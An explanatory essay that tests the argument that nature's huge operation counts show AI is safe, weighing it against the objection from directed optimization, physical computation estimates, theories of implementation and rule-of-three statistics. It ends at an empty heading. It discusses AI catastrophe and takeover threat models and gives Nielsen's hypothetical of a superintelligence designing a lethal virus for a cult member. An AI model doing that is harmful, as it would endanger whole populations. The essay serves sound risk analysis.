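# Does nature's vast computation tell us anything about AI risk? Operation counts and directed optimization

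## The argument and the objection to it

Many physicists and computer scientists use the word "computation" for much more than what computers do. A gas, a thunderstorm, a living cell and a brain all change from one state to another according to rules, so each can be described as processing information. In this sense, nature processes far more information than all the machines people have built, and it has done so for billions of years without ending the world. Some people conclude that artificial intelligence should be safe too, since data centres add comparatively little computation.

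The conclusion is an answer to the worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that ends human civilization or kills most people. People who worry about this usually reply that the danger lies in search aimed at outcomes, and that the number of operations is a poor measure of that danger.

An operation is one elementary step of information processing. What counts as a step depends on the level of description. In a computer it may be the flip of a switch or the addition of two numbers; in a storm it may be a collision between two molecules, or the change in a cubic metre of air over one second. The usual unit for AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s measures the number per second. Developers use the total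 to describe the size of a training run, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Raw computation is the number of operations in a process, regardless of what they lead to.

### Four premises

The premises below are a reconstruction, since no published statement of the whole argument has turned up.

1. Nature has performed N operations.
2. None of them caused a catastrophe.
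3. An AI system performs n operations, and n is far smaller than N.
4. An operation in an AI system is no likelier to cause a catastrophe than an operation in nature.

Therefore the risk from the AI system is tiny.

Let p be the chance that one natural operation causes a catastrophe, and N the number of operations nature has performed. If a long safe record supports any inference about p, premises 1 and 2 imply that p is at most roughly 1/N. Premise 4 applies the same limit to each of the AI system's n operations. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is at most n × p, so the risk is at most about n/N. If nature had performed a trillion times as many operations as the system, for example, the risk would be at most about one in a trillion.

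The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which can be read in two ways. On one reading, it concerns a single operation in isolation. One multiplication or one molecular collision is harmless on its own. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't help the argument. A single letter does no more harm in an order to open fire than in a shopping list, but nobody would judge how dangerous the order is by its length.

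The argument needs the other reading of premise 4, on which the system's average risk (its total risk divided by n) is no greater than nature's (its total risk divided by N). Multiplying both sides by n gives the conclusion almost immediately. On this reading, premise 4 is very nearly the conclusion itself, so it needs support from something other than the counts.

### The nearest published relative

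Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the mathematical software Mathematica, has come closest to making the argument in print. Wolfram (2023) argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that natural processes such as the weather are computations, and that many of them are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to go through all the steps. He expects the same of AI systems. People already live among natural processes that they cannot fully predict, and he thinks they will coexist with a "civilization of AIs" in much the same way. In a talk later that year, *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything*, Wolfram (2023) says that a world full of unpredictable computation is "really nothing new".

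Wolfram argues here from nature to AI, but without using N or n, and he does not conclude that the risk is tiny. He expects surprises, perhaps an AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age. He grants that nature could wipe people out, but feels that, accidents from space aside, the natural world is close enough to equilibrium to make this unlikely. He adds that AI systems are new and may be different.

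He also gives a reason to doubt premise 4 that doesn't depend on search. Humans and their ancestors have evolved alongside nature for billions of years, and their senses, minds and habits exploit its regularities. They have had no such time to adapt to AI. Some of nature's good record is therefore due to their adaptation to it, and that part would not carry over to a new kind of process, even one as aimless as the weather.

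Wolfram thinks a single dominant AI is unlikely in the long run, because no computational system can be best at everything. Whatever one system achieves, some other system can exceed it. He expects an ecosystem of AIs with no overall winner, though he allows that the shorter term may look different and that today's centralized systems carry some danger. The mathematical limit on any one system gives people little protection, because a system could fall far short of being best at everything and still be better than people at the things that determine who controls what.

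### The storm and the chess engine

The standard objection is to premise 4. Suppose a storm and a chess engine perform equally many operations at some agreed level of description. In the storm, pressure differences move air, water vapour condenses and releases heat, and each step follows from the one before. Nothing in the storm compares the places it might go. The engine lists the legal moves, works out possible replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best prospects. If the opponent blocks one attack, the engine finds another that leads to the same result. A mountain range in front of a storm changes where the rain falls, but the storm has no mechanism for finding another way to the city behind it.

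The engine searches, which means it generates candidates and uses feedback or a model to decide which to try or keep. Its model consists of the rules of chess and a way of scoring positions. Directed optimization is search that pushes outcomes toward a small target set, which is the group of outcomes that a process tends to reach or that rank highest by its criterion. The engine's target set is won positions, and it can push games toward them without wanting anything. A player choosing legal moves at random would almost never reach these positions against a competent opponent.

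So two processes can perform the same number of operations and have completely different effects. If an operation in an AI system is k times as likely to cause a catastrophe as one in nature, the ceiling on the risk becomes k × n/N. Premise 4 assumes that k is at most 1. The objection gives a reason to think k could be much larger, but it doesn't establish how much larger. With the trillion-to-one ratio used earlier, k would have to be near a trillion before the ceiling stopped being reassuring, and we can't tell from N and n whether search can multiply the odds by anything like that much. The comparison also doesn't imply that chess engines are dangerous, since their target set contains only chess positions.

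A second comparison avoids the need to count operations in a cloud. Wolfram points out that an untrained neural network (a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells) can have exactly the structure of ChatGPT and still produce text that nobody would find meaningful, which he calls "raw computation". The trained and untrained networks perform the same arithmetic for each word they produce and differ only in the numbers inside them. The match is imperfect because training itself took a great many operations. But those operations mattered because each round of adjustment brought the outputs closer to the examples. The same amount of arithmetic spent on random adjustments would have left the network no more useful than before.

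The physicist Michael Nielsen makes the objection about weapons in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He argues that dangerous new weapons seldom turn up by chance and are usually "the result of improved understanding directing a search", in answer to the suggestion that Ice-9, a destabilizing form of water, would have appeared already if it were possible. He also calculates that a one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Sunlight delivers far more energy than that to the Earth every second. Someone could therefore argue that, because nature has released an enormous number of joules without a nuclear explosion in any city and a bomb releases comparatively few, a joule in a bomb is no likelier to destroy a city than a joule of sunshine. That conclusion is absurd, because a bomb's designers have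 arranged where and how fast the energy comes out. Premise 4 has the same form, so its defenders need to explain why the arrangement of operations should matter less than the arrangement of joules.

### What a defender of premise 4 could say

One candidate for that reason is Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which implies that all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can do the same kinds of computation. The Trajectory's *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a "Successor" Exist?*, the host's summary of a podcast interview with Wolfram, applies this to weather and geology, whose computation may be as sophisticated as the human mind's. If a storm's computation is as sophisticated as a brain's, it may also be as sophisticated as an AI system's.

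But the principle is about what systems can compute, and premise 4 is about what their operations do to the world. Wolfram himself makes this distinction. He thinks human brains are not computationally special in general, but that their particular history and accumulated knowledge are special. Only brains have designed a nuclear weapon, even if storms are equally sophisticated.

A better reply is to deny that AI systems engage in directed optimization. According to Wolfram, AIs without human input would wander through the space of possible computations, and most of what they did would look random and pointless, much as most of nature does not seem to be "achieving a purpose". In a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI threatens human existence, Wolfram also questioned whether AI systems would necessarily become goal-directed, according to the description of the MLST podcast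 episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024).

This is a sensible place to resist the objection. If a system selects nothing for its results, the comparison with a storm is fair. But people do not build AI systems to act aimlessly. In the same talk in which Wolfram describes aimless AIs, he also describes people defining what they want and AI making it happen, so the user supplies the target set. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of a doomsday cult member who asks an artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task, to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The system needs no goal of its own to do this. To defend premise 4 this way, someone would have to show that the system and its users together do no dangerous searching, and doubts about machine goals address only the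 system's part.

A defender could also accept that AI systems will have goals but deny that most goals are lethal. Wolfram seems to have leaned that way during the debate. Tahp's *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion* reports Wolfram's intuition that a world full of varied goals would resemble the full range of mollusc shells, each with some place in its environment. The account is second-hand, and its writer already believes that powerful AI will kill everyone. Still, it describes a real disagreement about which target sets are dangerous under strong optimization, and neither side's position depends on how many operations anything performed.

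### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about nature and AI often confuse three claims: that raw computation is harmless, that operation counts are irrelevant to risk, and that only directed optimization is dangerous. The claims sound similar, but someone can consistently accept one and reject another.

Raw computation is harmless, in the sense that matters here, if no number of operations is enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. Even if that is true, the number of operations can still be relevant to risk. The size of a pile of dry wood affects how much will burn, even though the wood does not light itself. Similarly, if extra operations make a search more thorough, the count helps in assessing a system that searches, though it is almost useless for assessing a storm. If counts were always irrelevant, however, raw computation would have to be harmless, because any number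 of operations that was enough by itself to cause a catastrophe would be relevant.

The claim that only directed optimization is dangerous is much stronger, but false as stated. A large enough asteroid could kill most people, though nothing directs it. Fire is a more familiar example. Nielsen uses it to argue against the intuition that large effects need large inputs. One person can start a fire for nothing, and it may cause many deaths and billions of dollars in damage. He cites an estimate that fire caused $55 billion in losses in the United States in 2014, on top of $273 billion spent on protecting against it.

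Fires on Earth fall well short of catastrophe as defined above, but Nielsen also imagines a planet where a fire would be catastrophic. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sands are grains of magnesium with a thin protective coat of oxide. Fire is unknown there and would seem impossible to anyone ignorant of the chemistry. Someone who understood it could make a little oxygen and a strong spark, and the sands would burn across the planet, breaking down the carbon dioxide for more oxygen as they went. The directed optimization happens beforehand, in finding out that the sands can burn and how to light them, and the burning itself involves no search. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) raises the possibility that Earth is similar, with an easy recipe for ending humanity that a superintelligence could find but people can't.

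Someone might hold that directed optimization is behind every catastrophe and still deny that raw computation is harmless. Undirected chemistry on the early Earth eventually gave rise to evolution, which produced brains. If enough undirected computation tends to produce directed optimization, then quantity alone could be indirectly dangerous.

The objection to premise 4 does not depend on any of these three claims, so refuting one of them does not repair the argument. The objection requires only that an operation in a system that searches might be far more likely to cause a catastrophe than one in a storm, and that nobody has given a good reason to rule this out. If a sceptic showed, for instance, that larger training runs reliably produce more capable systems, that would prove operation counts relevant but also make premise 4 harder to believe.

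## How much computation nature performs and what is being counted

In Premise 1, nature performs a total of N operations, and the rest of the argument divides by N. Researchers arrive at N either by calculating the most operations that the laws of physics allow, or by choosing a kind of event, such as the breaking of a chemical bond, and estimating how often it occurs. Their totals range from about 10^40 (a 1 followed by 40 zeros) for life on Earth, on a narrow count, to 10^120 for the universe, on the widest count.

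### The quantum ceiling

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change. An observer can tell two states of a system apart with certainty only if they are orthogonal, meaning their mathematical overlap is zero. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009), Levitin and Toffoli therefore treat a move from one state to an orthogonal one as the elementary step of a computation, like a bit flipping from 0 to 1. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved in the 1990s that a system's average energy limits how soon it can take such a step.

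The proof treats a state as a sum of components, each with a definite energy above the lowest the system can have. Component k has energy Eₖ and weight wₖ. The weights add up to 1, and the average energy E is the sum of wₖ × Eₖ. Each component rotates like the hand of a clock, and after t seconds it has turned through an angle of Eₖt/ħ, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t has a cosine part and a sine part:

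C = sum of wₖ cos(Eₖt/ħ)

S = sum of wₖ sin(Eₖt/ħ)

For any x that is zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component and adding up gives:

C ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ + S)

When the two states are orthogonal, C and S are both zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), so t is at least πħ/(2E). If one step takes at least that long, a system with energy E can take at most 2E/(πħ) steps per second.

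In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates how fast a one-kilogram laptop could compute if it used all of its energy for logic, including the energy in its mass. By E = mc², that energy is about 9 × 10^16 joules, so the maximum rate, 2E/(πħ), is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the work among many parts doesn't raise the total, because each part then has less energy and runs proportionally slower. The figure applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin show that a system passing through a long sequence of different states can go only half as fast.

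The formula depends on the energy of the matter but not on its arrangement, so a kilogram of granite has the same limit as a kilogram of computer chips. Lloyd explains that real laptops fall far short of the limit because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it performs no logic, and because they use billions of electrons to register a single bit. He adds that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach the limit.

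In a second paper, *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same reasoning to all the matter within the cosmic horizon since the Big Bang and gets about 10^120 operations. He considers it uncontroversial that this number is an upper bound on what the matter could have computed if it had all been one computer, and a lower bound on the operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. The argument from nature needs the universe to have actually performed 10^120 operations, a reading Lloyd calls more controversial. That reading counts every sufficiently large change in any piece of the universe as an operation. Most of those operations would be particles moving and interacting, and the universe would be "computing" only what it does next.

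*On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* suggests that energy might be the rate of low-level computing, under a suitable definition of "amount of computing". A defender of the argument could adopt that definition, but N would then measure only how much energy exists and for how long. Under this definition, a stone computes as fast as anything else of the same mass can.

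There is also a dispute about whether energy alone limits the speed of computation. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer that carries out any number of logic gates (the basic steps of a computation) while passing through roughly three orthogonal (fully distinguishable) states. At any moment it is highly uncertain which gate the machine has reached, but the timings of the gates are correlated, so they still happen in the right order. The whole run takes about as long as the minimum time for flipping one bit. Jordan concludes that energy alone sets no speed limit, and that a limit needs further assumptions, for example about how tightly information can be packed or how fast it can travel. *Quantum speed limits (2017)*, a review of the field, reports the same point. Counting logic gates is therefore different from counting changes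 to a distinguishable state, even at the most basic level of physics, because a computer can perform a million gates while passing through about three distinguishable states.

### The cost of erasing a bit

The other well-known physical limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. In the early 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the record of the bit's earlier value must end up in the random motion of nearby molecules, as heat.

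Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation uses about 10^-16 joules per operation, some 35,000 times as much.

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy a computer must dissipate to erase a bit of information, but many operations erase nothing. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 loses no information, because flipping it again restores the original, so physics sets no minimum energy for it. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle work using only reversible steps like this one. Real machines make errors, though, and Reilly and Lloyd point out that correcting them means erasing the record of those errors, which does dissipate energy.

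Landauer's limit gives the maximum number of bits a system can erase per second at a given power consumption. Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) applies it to a brain running on 20 watts and gets at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Sandberg seems to have used too low an energy per bit. At 37°C, kT ln 2 is about 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, which lowers the maximum to about 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

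This is also an upper limit, and the brain may be far below it. Sandberg cites work on a simple neuron model in which the network loses about one bit of information each time a neuron fires. With 100 billion neurons firing about once a second, a brain would lose about 10^11 bits per second, which is about one 70-billionth of the limit.

### What living things do

Lloyd and Reilly's *Natural Intelligence* (2025) is the most ambitious attempt to count things that actually happen. It counts "bio-ops", defined as elementary molecular changes with a biologically active function. In practice, these are mostly the making or breaking of chemical bonds in living things.

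Lloyd and Reilly start from the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Of this, 10^16 to 10^17 watts is available to organisms, and photosynthesis captures 1 to 3 per cent of that as chemical energy, or 10^14 to 10^15 watts. A strong chemical bond holds a few electron volts of energy (one electron volt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), and weaker bonds hold a tenth of that or less. Dividing the power by the energy per bond gives 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second for all life on Earth. Lloyd and Reilly then multiply by four billion years to get 10^50 to 10^52 bio-ops over the history of life, which assumes that life has always performed them at today's rate.

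They did this after trying to check an earlier estimate by Philip Kurian and getting rather different numbers. By their account, Kurian's lower bound is about ten orders of magnitude below theirs, and his upper bound is eight to ten orders above. His lower bound counts photons from certain protein fibres inside cells. His upper bound assumes that living matter devotes its entire mass-energy to computing, as in Lloyd's imaginary laptop. The estimates for the same biosphere over the same period therefore differ by a factor of about 10^20, almost entirely because they count different things.

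Lloyd and Reilly also estimate that a single human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, about as many as all the world's computers and phones together. Their stated inputs give a lower range. A body uses about 100 watts, and they say 1 to 10 per cent of that goes into bio-ops, which use 0.1 to 1 electron volt each. That works out at 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 bio-ops per second. The published range fits if all 100 watts go into bio-ops. The error is small compared with the disagreement with Kurian, but it does affect the claim that one person equals all the computers in the world.

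An older estimate covers only DNA. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (2015), by Hanna Landenmark, Duncan Forgan and Charles Cockell, puts the total at about 5 × 10^37 base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code. Cells transcribe, or read, DNA at a few tens of letters per second, so if they read all of it at once, the biosphere would perform about 10^39 "nucleotide operations" per second. That is at least 10,000 times Lloyd and Reilly's figure for all the chemistry of life, even though reading DNA is only part of that chemistry.

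The two figures can't both be rates of things that actually happen. Even at a tenth of an electron volt per letter, 10^39 operations per second would need 1.6 × 10^19 watts, nearly a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Landenmark and colleagues present their figure as potential computing power, and it has to be read that way. Most DNA is idle at any given moment. Like Lloyd's figure, 10^39 is an upper limit, though it is calculated for a particular kind of machinery rather than from energy alone.

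### Brains and evolution

Estimates for a single brain vary almost as much. Lloyd and Reilly assume 10^11 neurons, each firing ten times a second and having 1,000 synapses (the junctions where it passes signals to other cells). They also assume that each firing releases 10,000 signalling molecules at each synapse, which gives 10^19 molecular events per second. Counting only the firing of neurons and synapses gives 10^15 to 10^18, and counting only the information in the electrical spikes gives a few times 10^12.

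Sandberg collects other estimates of the brain's computation. In 1989, Ralph Merkle estimated 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second from the brain's energy supply. The research group AI Impacts gathered several estimates and found a median of 10^18. Sandberg himself once used 10^22 to 10^25, to be safe. He remarks that anyone who calculates an energy requirement from an assumed number of brain operations can get any answer they like. He is criticizing the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued that a computer matching the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. At the average efficiency of computers at the time, that implies about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain.

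In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith instead estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does, given the right software. One of his methods multiplies the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reproduce the effect of each, giving 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough.

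In the same year Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used figures of this kind to estimate the computation behind the evolution of human intelligence in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at a typical time, most of them as simple as a nematode worm, and that each performed the equivalent of about 10^4 FLOP/s. Over roughly a billion years this comes to about 10^41 FLOP. The estimate is so much smaller than Lloyd and Reilly's because it includes only the computation done by nerve cells.

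Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model Grok 4. That was Epoch's largest estimate for any model at the time, and developers may well have exceeded it since.

| System | Estimate | What counts as one operation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 in total | Change to a distinguishable state (ceiling) | Lloyd |
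| One kilogram of any matter | 5.4 × 10^50 per second | Change to a distinguishable state (ceiling) | Lloyd |
| All DNA on Earth | 10^39 per second | One letter transcribed, if all DNA were active | Landenmark and colleagues |
| All life on Earth | 10^33 to 10^35 per second | One chemical bond made or broken | Lloyd and Reilly |
| Life since its origin | 10^50 to 10^52 in total | One chemical bond made or broken | Lloyd and Reilly |
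| Nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 in total | FLOP in an equivalent computer | Cotra |
| One human brain | 10^19 per second | One signalling molecule released or bound | Lloyd and Reilly |
| One human brain | 10^15 per second | FLOP in a computer of equal ability | Carlsmith |
| All computers on Earth | 10^20 to 10^22 per second | One processor operation | Lloyd and Reilly |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 in total | FLOP | Epoch AI |

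If each brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. The Grok 4 training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which humanity would match in about 62 seconds and one person in nearly 16,000 years. The time for humanity would be about an hour and three-quarters if a brain performs only 10^13 FLOP/s, and a little over half a second if it performs 10^17. At 10^15, humanity would match a training run a hundred times larger in less than two hours.

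The one-minute figure depends on treating Carlsmith's 10^15 as the amount of computation a brain performs, but he offers it as the amount a computer would need to match one. Comparisons like this make the argument from nature appealing.

### Whether the estimates share a unit

Dividing n by N makes sense only if both are counts of the same thing, and no conversion factor between FLOPs, broken chemical bonds and synaptic events follows from physics. A FLOP is an arithmetic operation, while breaking a chemical bond separates two atoms. A synaptic event is somewhere in between, since it involves thousands of molecules and its effect on the receiving cell depends on the cell's other inputs.

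Even for computers, the total depends on what counts as an operation. In his 2002 paper on the universe, Lloyd estimated that computers had performed at most 10^31 operations in the previous two years, which by his inputs is about 10^23 per second. In 2025 he and Reilly put the world's computers at 10^20 to 10^22 per second. The later figure is lower because it counted operations at a coarser level, whereas the 2002 estimate, which Lloyd deliberately set high, allowed 100,000 elementary logical operations for every tick of a processor's clock.

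Estimates in FLOP for natural systems have a further problem, because they measure the computation needed to simulate a system or match its abilities. In Sandberg's example, simulating a single neuron for one millisecond takes about 1,200 FLOP with the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. A simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 and may be good enough to get the behaviour right. The neuron does the same thing in either case, but counting operations by simulation would give it about ninety times as many under the first model as under the second.

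The computation needed to match an ability can be just as misleading. Sandberg notes that sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, an hour of thought would be 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while a standard sorting program needs about 10,000 comparisons. So a brain that takes 10^15 FLOP/s to imitate can't apply all of that to whatever task it is given. And a computer that sorts faster than everyone alive may have no other human abilities.

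Different kinds of operations can be compared by converting them into energy. The graphics chip in Sandberg's paper used about 0.04 billionths of a joule per FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 2 × 10^16 joules, which all the photosynthesis on Earth captures in between 20 seconds and three and a half minutes. Newer chips are more efficient, so this overstates the energy needed. Dividing that energy by the 0.1 to 1 electron volt in a bio-op gives about 10^35 to 10^36 operations for the run.

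The conversion changes the ratio by a factor of between roughly 250 million and 2.5 billion. Counting one FLOP as one broken bond makes the training run between 5 × 10^-24 and 5 × 10^-26 of the computation in the history of life. Measuring both sides in bond-sized parcels of energy raises that fraction to about 10^-15 or 10^-16. Only the energy measure treats both sides alike, but it ignores computation altogether, so a fire that released as much energy as the training run used would get the same score.

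Computer scientists have no agreed measure of how much computation a physical system performs, and Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, list this among the field's open problems. One proposal they discuss is to record a system's behaviour as a string of symbols and measure how fast the length of the shortest program that reproduces the string grows as the string gets longer. A perfectly random string gets the highest possible score because it cannot be compressed. The measure would therefore be of little use unless researchers could first separate the computation from the noise, which is hard to do in a storm or a hot gas.

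### Does a rock run every program?

All the estimates above depend on the assumption that there is a fact about which operations a system performs. Some philosophers deny this. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules).

His method is easy to apply to a rock. Light, heat and vibration keep changing the rock slightly, so over six seconds it passes through six different physical states. To make it run a program that alternates between A and B, someone can label the first, third and fifth states "A" and the second, fourth and sixth states "B". Under this labelling, the rock alternates between A and B for the six seconds, as the program requires. The same states would count as running a different program if they were labelled differently.

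John Searle made a similar claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He argues that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, and that a big enough wall is running every program. Searle concludes that computation isn't a physical property and exists only relative to someone who interprets the object.

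Wolpert and Korbel prove a more limited result that doesn't rely on labelling after the fact. Some physical systems can act as universal computers, which take a program and data as input and run the program on the data. An observer can read such a system as a machine for one particular program by considering only the starting states that contain that program. Since there are infinitely many programs, the same system can be read as performing infinitely many different computations. They add that many natural systems allow more than one reading even if they aren't universal.

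Dodig Crnkovic and Giovagnoli (2012), in *Computing Nature*, defend the view that the universe continually computes its own next state. They acknowledge the common objection that it is then hard to see what would not be a computer. They reply that all matter consists of atoms, yet nobody takes this to mean that there are no differences between things. Likewise, they say, computation goes on at many levels, from particles to cells to societies, and differs from one level to another. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it makes premise 1 harder to use, because counting operations, unlike counting atoms, requires first choosing a level.

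If Putnam and Searle are right, N can be any number, because an observer can find as many operations as they like even in a wall. The same is true of n, because a chip training an AI model is also a physical object with many parts, and an observer can read any number of extra programs into it. Premises 1 and 3 would then have no content, and n/N would have no definite value, so it could not be called small.

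### Ways to rule the rock out

David Chalmers replied to Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure matches the structure of the program. The match must include what the system would have done in other circumstances. A working computer meets this condition because it follows its program from every state the program allows. Putnam's labels cover only the six states that the rock happened to pass through. If someone had kicked the rock in the third second, it would have entered a state with no label, and the program would not have specified what came next.

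Chalmers found that this requirement is not enough. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial attached could satisfy it for simple automata that take no input. He therefore requires the states to have parts. Each part of the program's state must correspond to a separate part of the system, and the system's parts must affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects have the parts needed to implement the word processor WordStar.

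A storm passes Chalmers's test for some computations, since its pressures and temperatures affect one another according to rules. He accepts that every physical system implements some computation. His account is therefore compatible with premise 1, and N has a definite value once we fix a level of description, but we then have to count the AI system's operations at that level too. A defender who counts molecular events for the storm and FLOP for the data centre makes N look larger, or n smaller, than it should be on his account.

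Gualtiero Piccinini sets a stricter condition in *Physical Computation* (2015). He defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process states according to a rule that depends on the differences between the states, not on what they are made of. A pocket calculator qualifies, and so would one built from water pipes. A stomach has a function too, but it doesn't compute, because digestion depends on what the food is made of. Storms, rivers and gases have no function, so on this account they don't compute.

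Piccinini's account would remove most of N, including all the weather and geology. Lloyd and Reilly require a bio-op to have a biological function, which brings them closer to Piccinini than Lloyd was in 2002. But most of the bonds they count break to release energy or build tissue, and Piccinini would presumably exclude those. That leaves mainly nervous systems and perhaps some of the machinery that controls genes. If Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is a fair guide to the total for nervous systems, the Grok 4 run is about 5 × 10^-15 of it, which is still small enough for premise 3 to hold. However, the record now consists of animals pursuing food and mates, and no longer includes the aimless processes that made the argument persuasive.

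In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To get a move out of it, someone would need one procedure for turning a chess position into a state of the water and another for turning the water's later state into a move. Aaronson asks whether the waterfall makes finding the move any easier. If the two procedures together take as much work as finding the move without the waterfall, then the procedures account for all the chess computation and the waterfall contributes nothing to it.

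Wolpert and Korbel discuss a similar condition, that neither the encoding nor the decoding may hide any significant computation. In the extreme case they want to exclude, the encoding has already worked out the answer and the physical system only has to stay as it is. They say researchers very often impose this condition but almost never state it, and they treat it as an optional addition to their own definition of computing. One way to enforce it is to require both steps to be easy, meaning that the time they take grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They recognize that this rule may be too strict for systems that can themselves solve harder problems, and suggest a looser version for those.

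Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer made of billiard balls in a container with angled walls. A ball at a certain place stands for 1, and no ball there stands for 0. Anyone can set up the input or read the output by looking, so the calculation must happen in the collisions. The same number of balls in an ordinary box would collide just as many times, but someone would need to know the answer already to read an addition out of those collisions.

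On Aaronson's test, a count of operations means little until someone says which problem the operations help to solve. A storm's operations determine what it will do next, in full detail and on time, which no weather service can match. But they don't help anyone win a game of chess or design a virus, because the person decoding the storm would have to supply everything the answer required. A defender of premise 1 can keep N as large as they like by including every storm there has ever been, but nearly all of those operations only determined where the air and water would be a moment later.

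## When a safe record in nature is evidence about something new

If a process has run many times without a catastrophe, statisticians can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the chance that the next run causes one. The argument from nature needs a similar method to infer a low risk per operation from a safe record.

### The rule of three

Suppose there have been N independent trials, each with the same chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all N pass safely is (1 − p)^N. The larger p is, the less likely a long safe record becomes. To find the 95 per cent upper bound, set the chance of the record to 5 per cent and solve for p:

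(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/N. If p were any higher, a record this clean would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. For example, if 300 patients take a new drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate of serious reactions could still be as high as about 1 in 100. Requiring 99.9 per cent confidence raises the bound only to 6.9/N.

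If N is 10^40 for nature, near the low end of the estimates for life on Earth, then p is at most 3 × 10^-40 per operation. If n is 10^27 for the AI system, about twice the Grok 4 training run, then the risk from the whole run is at most n × p, or 3 × 10^-13. That is about one in three trillion, and a larger N would make it smaller.

### Splitting the record into classes

This calculation assumes that every natural operation tests the same thing. But the doctors would have learned very little about the new drug from 300 patients who took a different one. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as relevantly similar to a new case. Suppose only a share f of nature's operations belong to the AI system's reference class. The record then contains fN relevant trials, so p is at most 3/(fN) and the risk from the AI system is at most 3n/(fN).

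| Share of natural operations in the class (f) | Relevant trials | Bound on the AI system's risk |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10^40 | 3 × 10^-13 |
| One in a million | 10^34 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| One in a billion | 10^31 | 3 × 10^-4 |
| One in a trillion | 10^28 | 0.3 |
| 3 × 10^-13 | 3 × 10^27 | 1 |

When f falls to 3n/N, which is 3 × 10^-13 here, the bound reaches 1. Below that it says nothing, since every probability is at most 1. (Multiplying n by p slightly overstates large risks. The exact figure in the last row is 63 per cent, which is no more comforting.)

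The objection to premise 4 was that an AI operation might be k times as dangerous as a natural one, and that we could not tell from N and n how large k might be. The formula partly answers this. Narrowing the class to a fraction f of the original operations multiplies the bound by 1/f, so the record is consistent with k being as large as about 1/f.

The counts do not determine f, however, and both sides can abuse this. A defender of the argument can put everything that changes state into one class. A critic can insist that each new thing is unique, which makes f zero for AI systems but also for harmless new products. Justifying a class requires an account of how the damage would happen, because that determines which differences between past and new cases matter.

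### What the formula assumes

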